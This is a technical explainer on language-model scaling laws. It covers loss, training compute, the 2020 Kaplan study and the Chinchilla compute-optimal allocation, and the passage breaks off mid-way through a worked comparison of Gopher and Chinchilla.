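# Scaling Laws for Language Models, the Chinchilla Result, and Forecasts of Capability from Growing Compute

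## What scaling laws measure and how forecasts use them

Scaling laws for language models describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers enlarge it, train it on more text and use more computation in training. To find them, researchers train many fairly small models, plot the error against size, data or computation, fit a curve, and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. Developers use these curves to plan very large models, which they can usually afford to train only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They therefore need to get the model's size right before training begins. Forecasters combine the same curves with projections of computing power to estimate what AI systems will be able to do several years ahead. How well this can work depends on what the curves measure, which is prediction error,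 a much narrower quantity than ability.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at each position its models output 50,257 probabilities that add up to 1. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. A model computes its probabilities from the input text and a large store of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size, and the number of tokens it trains on, written D, is the amount of training data.

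Training starts from random parameters. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised those probabilities, and repeats with the next batch. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, and D can run into the trillions. This stage is called pretraining, and it is the only stage that the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws describe. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities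 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

Pretraining reduces an error called the loss. At a single position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 after "the cat sat on the", and "mat" does come next, the loss there is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. It would be 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its positions. If a model gives the correct tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05, the four losses are 1.39, 0.69, 0.22 and 3.00. Their average is 1.32, and more than half of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.05.

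Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Spreading probability evenly over 50,257 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model begins. Some writers call the loss log-perplexity. Better prediction also allows text to be stored in fewer bits. With a suitable code, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.25 takes two bits to store, and one it gave a probability of 0.5 takes one. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

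Researchers have to measure a model's loss on text that is new to the model, since it could otherwise score well by memorising. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the loss from the training runs themselves because no run in their analysis went through the whole collection of training text even once. A quoted loss also means little without the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to guess and computer code is more predictable than novels. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, counts this among the two obvious problems with comparing companies by perplexity. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text partly solves the problem, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues did that when they compared their model with other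 developers' models.

### Counting training compute

Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a standard model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which turns the input text into probabilities, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass then finds how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. At each layer, it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used to repeat the process for the preceding layer. Each of these calculations is about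 the same size as the forward one, so the backward pass adds about 4 operations. Using the finished model requires no backward pass, so reading or writing a token takes only about 2 × N operations.

A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, for instance, needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

These figures are for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need almost 19 years to train it, so developers spread such runs over thousands of chips.

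Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compare each token with earlier ones. The formula leaves out the computation for these comparisons, which grows with the length of the text rather than with N. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small when the network is wide compared with the length of the passages it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the formula against an operation-by-operation count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. An error of that size hardly matters in forecasts expressed in factors of ten. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters used.

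Since C depends on the product of N and D, the same compute budget can train models of very different sizes. The 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP above could also train a model with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. A split between parameters and tokens is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss possible for the budget. Chinchilla's split is 20 tokens per parameter.

### Reading a power law

The curves that researchers fit to these measurements are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The area of a square is a familiar case: double the side, and the area grows fourfold, whether the square is a stamp or a field. For loss and compute the relation has the form

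L = k × C^(−a)

where k is a constant and the exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues put a at about 0.05 for well-allocated compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − a × log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −a. Scaling plots use logarithmic axes, on which each equal step represents multiplication by ten, so that a power law appears as a straight line. Forecasters can then extend the line to larger values of C.

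The straight line can mislead because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less, in absolute terms, than the one before. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with the first increase and to 2.38 with the second, which would need ten times as much additional compute. A small exponent makes the loss easier to predict, but halving the loss at this exponent would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

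Researchers had drawn such lines before 2020. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of processor time to test translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. The exponents for language models were 0.06 to 0.09, while most theoretical work had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs moved the line down without making it steeper. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) combined model size and data in a single formula. They predicted the error at full size with an average miss of under 5%, using models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data.

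A power law also holds only over a limited range. Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve that starts flat, because the model has too little data to do better than guess. Their image classifiers stayed in this region until they had about 25 images of each kind of object. Error then falls as a power law until, in principle, the curve flattens again at a level of error that no amount of training can remove. The team saw this final region only in toy problems.

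### The loss that scaling cannot remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. If writers follow "she poured herself a cup of" with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, a perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is the irreducible loss, written E. It is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Scaling can reduce only the excess loss, which is the loss minus E.

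Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formulas. They knew that it must be above zero, but they saw no sign that their models were getting near it. Hoffmann and colleagues included it and wrote the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with one term for the model's limited size and one for its limited training. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the measured losses, and so is E. Their estimate of E was 1.69. Nobody can observe that number directly. It comes from the way the curve bends, well below any loss that the experiments reached.

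How large an improvement looks depends on whether it is measured in total loss or in excess loss above E, and on the value of E. Suppose a new model lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.90, a fall of 5%. If E is 1.69, the excess loss falls from 0.31 to 0.21, or by about a third. If E is 1.80, it falls from 0.20 to 0.10, or by half.

The loss floor E also matters for extrapolation. When the excess loss above E follows a power law with an exponent of 0.15 and makes up a third of the total loss, the total falls for a while as if its own exponent were 0.05. Over a short range, a pure power law and a power law with a floor are therefore hard to tell apart on a plot. They separate further out, in the range that forecasts for much larger models cover, because the pure power law approaches zero while the other levels off at E.

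### From compute to abilities

Forecasts that start from growing compute share an argument with three steps:

1. Training compute will grow by some factor over the period.
2. Given that growth, the loss will fall by a predictable amount.
3. As the loss falls, the abilities of the models will rise.

Each step relies on different evidence, and any of them can fail while the others hold. How fast compute grows depends on money, chips, electricity and time, and experiments on small models provide no evidence about it. Forecasters often estimate that compute will grow 1,000-fold in five years.

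The fall in loss is the part of the forecast that scaling laws address, and it has the strongest evidence. Predicting it still requires extrapolating beyond the measurements. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested extrapolation across a gap of roughly a hundredfold in compute, with language models of at most 41 million parameters. The prediction also assumes that developers find enough text and divide each compute budget sensibly between model size and training data. Errors in the compute forecast have a limited effect on the predicted loss. With an exponent of 0.05, multiplying compute by 100 cuts the loss by 21%, and multiplying it by 30 cuts the loss by 16%.

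Forecasts are weakest at the step from loss to abilities. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any ability that people care about. The token that holds the answer to a sum counts no more than a comma. A fall of 0.1 might therefore reflect slightly better guesses everywhere or a large gain on a few hard passages, and the average alone cannot distinguish them. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting that overall strength is different from forecasting which skills will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted the skills that would come with them, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz.

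Much of what a finished system can do also comes from post-training and from the software around the model. Post-training adds skills that the pretraining loss does not measure, so Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the surrounding software the harness. This code builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, tracks its progress and calls it again until the task is done. Developers can improve both post-training and the harness without changing the base model or its loss.

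## Measuring how loss falls with scale: the 2020 study

Most forecasts of loss from compute build on a study that Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published in January 2020. They trained much larger language models than Rosenfeld and colleagues had, and also asked how a developer should use a fixed amount of compute. Their answer shaped the largest models of the next two years, but it was wrong, and their own equations contained a sign of the error.

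### The experiment

The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team held back 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to almost the whole collection. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of the passages and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes before each update of its parameters.

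Most runs used the same schedule of 250,000 steps, each of which adjusted the model using a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each of these runs processed about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a fixed curve.

The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers the network can work with. This makes little difference in a large model, but in a small one the table can hold most of the parameters. A network with two layers and a width of 128, for example, has 6.4 million parameters in the table and about 390,000 elsewhere. Models of different depths fell on one line when the team left the table out, but were more scattered when the team included it.

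The arrangement of a model's parameters hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones, and the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. Forecasters can therefore describe a future model by its size alone. The type of network did matter, though. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones.

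Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. Loss on these texts fell along with loss on WebText2, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

### One limit at a time

A model's loss can be high because the model is small, it has seen little text, or its training ended early. To measure the effect of one of these limits, the team had to make sure the other two were not limiting the model's performance. They fitted three laws this way.

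| What grows | What the team did about the other limits | Fitted loss | Fall in loss for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Used the full collection and trained until the loss had almost stopped falling | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Tokens, D | Used one large model and stopped when the test loss stopped falling | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, C | Chose the best model size for each budget, with ample data and small batches | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

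The compute law expresses C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the parameter law gives a loss of 2.30, and doubling the number of parameters would lower it by 5%.

Compute has the smallest exponent because a developer must divide any extra compute between a larger model and more training. The raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.057, but the fixed batch size had wasted compute, especially in the small runs. Correcting for this waste lowered the exponent to 0.050, the figure Kaplan and colleagues recommended for predictions.

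The evidence behind the three laws is uneven. The compute law held as compute grew by a factor of about 100 million, and the parameter law held as model size grew by a factor of about a million, but the data law was tested over a factor of only a few hundred. The team had no theory to explain the laws and acknowledged that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

### Too large a model for the data

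A model that sees the same limited text again and again starts to learn its accidents, such as the exact wording of particular pages. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text stalls or rises. This is overfitting, and it gets worse as the model grows relative to the data. Kaplan and colleagues described it by combining the parameter law and the data law:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

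Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are constants. The second term in the brackets disappears with unlimited data, leaving the parameter law, and the first disappears with an unlimited model, leaving the data law. Fitting the whole formula at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from the values in the separate fits.

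With those values, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.32 with unlimited data, 2.37 with 22 billion tokens, and 2.62 with 2.2 billion. Making the model eight times as large would reduce the loss from 2.32 to 1.98 with unlimited data. With 2.2 billion tokens, the loss would fall only from 2.62 to 2.55, because the limited data would remove most of the benefit of the larger model.

The overfitting penalty depends on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to keep the penalty constant. Keeping it to around 2% takes about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens, or roughly all of WebText2. The formula fitted well except on the smallest training set, where one pass through the text took 40 steps.

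### Why the advice was to train large models briefly

The overfitting formula applies to models that train until they stop improving. Developers with a fixed compute budget face a different choice, since a larger model uses more compute per token and has to stop sooner. To find the best compromise, the team fitted a formula to the way the loss falls during training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

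S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size, and S_c is another constant. The first term is the loss the model would settle at if training never ended. The second is the loss that more training would remove.

If the developer makes the model 1% larger, the first term falls by about 0.077%. The budget then allows about 1% fewer steps, so the second term rises by about 0.76%. Enlarging the model therefore lowers the loss as long as the first term is more than about ten times the second. The loss is lowest when the second term is a tenth of the first, so training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

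Researchers at the time usually trained models for much longer, until the loss was within perhaps 2% of its final level, by the team's estimate. Stopping within 10% of the final level would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute. The larger model needs fewer steps because it learns more from each token.

From here the team worked out how size and data should grow with the budget:

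N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the best model would then have 5.4 times the parameters and train on 1.9 times the tokens. With a thousand times the compute, it would have about 155 times the parameters but train on only 6.5 times the tokens. Most of the additional tokens would go into larger batches, and the number of training steps would hardly change. The exponent of 0.73 came from finding the best model size at each level of compute, and the formula for the loss during training gave 0.71. Both figures come from the same set of runs, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

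Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for a given loss, the exact model size matters little. Any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This makes the best size hard to locate, and a small error in the exponent grows over a long extrapolation. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for 155 times the parameters with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, but only 32 times with an exponent of 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent close to 0.50 and attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's use of a single training schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of it to Kaplan's exclusion of embeddings from the parameter counts of small models.

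### The models that followed

In 2020 the advice looked well supported, and OpenAI acted on it within months. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, while the largest earlier dense model had 17 billion. They cited the scaling study as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

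GPT-3 also tested the compute law by extending the measurements by a factor of about 100, and the loss stayed close to the 2020 study's prediction. But the test could not show whether a smaller model trained on more data would have reached a lower loss, because Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their main models, from 125 million parameters upward, on the same 300 billion tokens.

Other developers kept enlarging their models but left the amount of data almost unchanged. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA built together, had 530 billion (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*).

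| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MT-NLG | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Rae and colleagues trained Gopher on 12.8% of the about 2.35 trillion tokens they had assembled, so a shortage of text does not explain this pattern in Gopher's case.

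Developers did not follow the 2020 formula exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, it would have recommended a larger model than GPT-3, with at least 300 billion parameters. MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, which under the formula called for about 30% more training tokens, but it was trained on 10% fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens to both the 2020 study and GPT-3's example. The field did adopt the study's general advice to use extra compute to train larger models.

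### Two laws that cannot both hold

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws would eventually contradict one another. Under the data law, a model trained on D tokens cannot get below a certain loss, however large it is. Under the allocation rule, D grows only as C^0.27, so this minimum loss falls slowly, as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or about C^(−0.026). The loss given by the compute law falls almost twice as steeply, as C^(−0.050). On logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and the steeper one starts higher, so they must cross.

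With the published constants, the compute law gives a loss of 2.11 at 100 petaflop/s-days, above the floor of 1.88, which is the lowest loss that the model's data allow. At about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, both are 1.67. At a million, the compute law gives 1.33, below the floor of 1.49. No model can have a loss below the floor, so at least one of the laws, or the allocation rule, must fail at or before the point where the two cross.

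The team put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a loss near 1.7 and a model of about a trillion parameters. Converted to FLOP, this is

10⁴ × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their figure for the crossing could be ten times too high or too low, since it depends heavily on the exact exponents. They also described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but two years later training budgets were close to it. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Rae and colleagues had counted 6.31 × 10²³, including results that the machines calculated twice to save memory. MT-NLG's budget, at 8.6 × 10²³, was almost exactly at the crossing. By then, developers were using the study's advice at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down.

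Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the crossing might mark the point where transformers have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Later evidence is against this. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher but four times the data, and it performed better, so there was still more to learn from text at that scale.

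A more ordinary explanation is that the allocation rule added data too slowly. If D grew as C^0.5 and the other constants stayed the same, the floor would fall as C^(−0.0475), nearly as fast as the loss in the compute law, and the two curves would cross only far beyond any feasible budget.

In October 2020, several of the same researchers found a similar crossing in models that predict small images pixel by pixel (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). Their tentative explanation was that part of the gain from scale comes from larger models learning more from each token, and that this part must run out once a model has learned all it can from a single pass through the data. The compute curve would then bend and follow the floor, and they added that the best balance between model size and data might change.

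The blogger nostalgebraist discussed this argument in *the scaling inconsistency* (2020) and expected the amount of data to soon replace model size as the main limit on performance. Yet for the next year and a half, developers still trained the largest models on about 300 billion tokens.

### Beyond text, and beyond loss

The advice may have survived partly because it seemed to hold for much more than language. Henighan and colleagues also trained transformers on video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75, close to the 0.73 for language. This surprised them, and they concluded that larger compute budgets should go mostly into larger models. But they defined model size as the first study did and estimated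 the best size by much the same method, so an error in the approach could have affected every domain.

They still could not measure the irreducible loss for language, even with GPT-3's results. They could measure it for images, which let them study what happens as a model approaches it. They took models trained to predict images and trained them further to recognise what the images showed. Recognition kept improving with model size as a power law, well past the point where the prediction loss had begun to level off. The last small reductions in loss evidently carried a good deal of useful information, so a forecaster who sees a loss curve flatten cannot assume that ability is flattening too.

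Ability may not rise as smoothly as loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in what a model can do. They compared loss to the size of an economy. Total output can grow steadily for decades, but the growth figures don't show which inventions are behind it.

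## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data: the Chinchilla study

A developer usually knows the compute budget before choosing a model, since it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a procedure for finding the best model for a given budget. Using three different methods, they found that developers should train much smaller models on much more data than the 2020 study had recommended. They then tested this finding by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher.

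### The problem and the training runs

The task is to choose N and D so that

L(N, D) is as low as possible, while 6 × N × D = C.

Once the compute budget C is fixed, the number of parameters determines the number of training tokens. A very small model gets plenty of text but has too few parameters to make good use of it, while a very large model uses up the budget after too little text. Loss is lowest at a size in between.

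To find the best split between model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of those in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, a mix of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles that DeepMind had assembled for Gopher.

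Anyone repeating the experiment needs to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In these runs, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If a run stops before its planned end, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is higher than with a shorter schedule. The team found clear harm once the planned length exceeded the actual length by more than 25%, so they set each run's schedule to the number of tokens it would use, whereas most runs in the 2020 study had shared one schedule.

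### The lower edge of the training curves

One way to find the best split is to look at the loss throughout each run. The team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They smoothed each run's training loss and plotted it against the compute used so far.

The lower edge of the overlapping curves shows the lowest loss that any run reached with a given amount of compute. At 1,500 points along this edge, the team recorded which run had the lowest loss, how many parameters its model had and how many tokens it had processed. All these points fell within the last 15% of their runs. A model was most efficient only when its learning rate had nearly finished falling, which is another reason to match the schedule to the run.

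Plotting the best model sizes against compute on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.50. The slope for training tokens was also 0.50, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

### IsoFLOP curves

The second method fixes the compute first. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving each model just enough tokens to use the budget up, and compared the final losses. A curve through models with the same training compute is an isoFLOP curve. The procedure has three steps:

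1. For each budget C, train models of different sizes N on D = C / (6N) tokens.
2. Plot the final loss against log N and fit a parabola, L = p × (log N)² + q × log N + r. Its lowest point, at log N = −q / (2p), gives the best size for that budget.
3. Plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Do the same for the tokens.

At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size and clearly higher for smaller and larger models. The fitted exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This method provides fewer data points than the training curves, but each comes from a finished model. The team repeated it with four budgets on each of two other text collections. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on code from GitHub, so the result did not depend on one particular mixture of text.

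IsoFLOP curves have since become one of the most common ways to fit a scaling law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have used them. The method also works on a small scale. Wang (2026) describes a version with four compute budgets and six network depths in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact code for training a language model. The best ratio there was about 10.5 tokens per parameter, roughly half of Chinchilla's, so a developer with a different design has reason to measure it again.

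Fitting a parabola also introduces a small error, because a parabola is symmetrical and the true loss curve is symmetrical only if parameters and data have the same exponent in the loss formula. Czech and colleagues tested the effect on artificial losses calculated from Chinchilla's published formula, with no random noise. The fitted minimum was off by well under 1% when the model sizes ran from half to twice the best size, and by a few percent when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. The percentage error was the same at every budget, so the exponents were still correct.

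Errors can be larger with real data. Using Meta's published runs for its Llama 3 models, Czech and colleagues found that fitting parabolas gave about 60% more tokens for the largest model than fitting the loss formula directly. Training with that split would have wasted only about 6.5% of the compute, because loss changes slowly near the best split.

### A formula for the loss

The third method fits the formula with a floor and two power-law terms to all the final losses:

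L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The model's limited size adds the size term, A / N^α, to the irreducible loss E, and its limited training adds the data term, B / D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and used a measure of error, the Huber loss, that gives outliers less weight than squaring the errors would. A search program improves the constants step by step, but it can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the team ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result:

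L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Both exponents are below 0.5. In theory, the size exponent is 0.5 for a simple two-layer network, and the data exponent can be at most 0.5 for this kind of training. The team suggested designing models and training methods to raise the exponents, so that each increase in scale would help more.

They calculated exponents of 0.46 for the best number of parameters and 0.54 for the best number of tokens from the formula. The table compares the methods, including the model each one gives for Gopher's budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

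| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best model for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion parameters, about 2.4 trillion tokens |

With ten times the compute, a developer following any of these results would use about three times the parameters and a little over three times the tokens. Under the 2020 rule, most of the increase would go into parameters.

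The agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be, because the loss formula was fitted to runs from the other two methods. Still, the results differ from the 2020 exponent of 0.73 by far more than the uncertainty. When the team repeated the isoFLOP analysis on 100 random samples of their data, the exponent for parameters mostly stayed between 0.46 and 0.53.

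### Deriving the best split

With a formula for the loss, finding the best split is a calculus problem. The budget fixes D = C / (6N), and substituting this leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−α × A × N^(−α−1) + β × B × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D again for C / (6N) gives a simple condition:

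α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With a fixed compute budget, making a model 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, but the model can then train on about 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β%. At the optimum, the fall in the size term equals the rise in the data term. If the fall is larger, the developer should make the model bigger, and if the rise is larger, the developer should use more data.

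To express the best N in terms of compute, substitute D = C / (6N) once more and collect the powers of N:

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C / 6)^β

Taking the root, and then using D = C / (6N), gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents add up to 1 because N × D grows in proportion to C. The exponent for parameters has β in the numerator because, when β is high, a modest amount of extra text lowers the data term a lot, so more of the additional compute can go into parameters.

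Dividing D by N gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D / N = (1 / G²) × (C / 6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero, so the best ratio is (B / A)^(1/α) at every compute budget. If α is larger than β, the ratio rises with the budget. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the exponent is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.097, so the best ratio rises by 25% with each tenfold increase in compute and almost doubles with a thousandfold increase.

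These calculations are sensitive to rounding, even in the third decimal place of the exponents, because the exponents apply to numbers in the billions and trillions. For Gopher's budget, the published constants give a best size of 32 billion parameters, although Hoffmann and colleagues reported 40 billion from the same fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise exponents in comments in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Those exponents, 0.3392 for α and 0.2849 for β, give 40 billion.

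### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues never state the rule in words. It comes from their tables, which list how many tokens a model of each size needs to be compute-optimal. Dividing those tokens by the number of parameters gives these ratios:

| Parameters | Training curves | IsoFLOP curves | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
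| 280 billion | 21 | 25 | 72 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

The training curves give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which barely changes from a billion parameters to 10 trillion. The main text of the paper shows only these estimates. Chinchilla's ratio is also 20. With this ratio held constant, the budget is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N², so a developer can estimate the best model size, N, as the square root of C / 120. For Gopher's budget, this gives 69 billion parameters.

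The loss formula gives a different ratio of tokens to parameters than the rule does, and the gap grows with model size. Besiroglu and colleagues traced much of the gap to an optimizer that stopped too early when fitting the formula. Their corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

A later check of the model sizes also supported the rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues reported differed by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the networks' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three different ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

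### Why Gopher was too large

The loss formula makes it possible to compare Gopher and Chinchilla term by term. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and trained on almost five times as many tokens:

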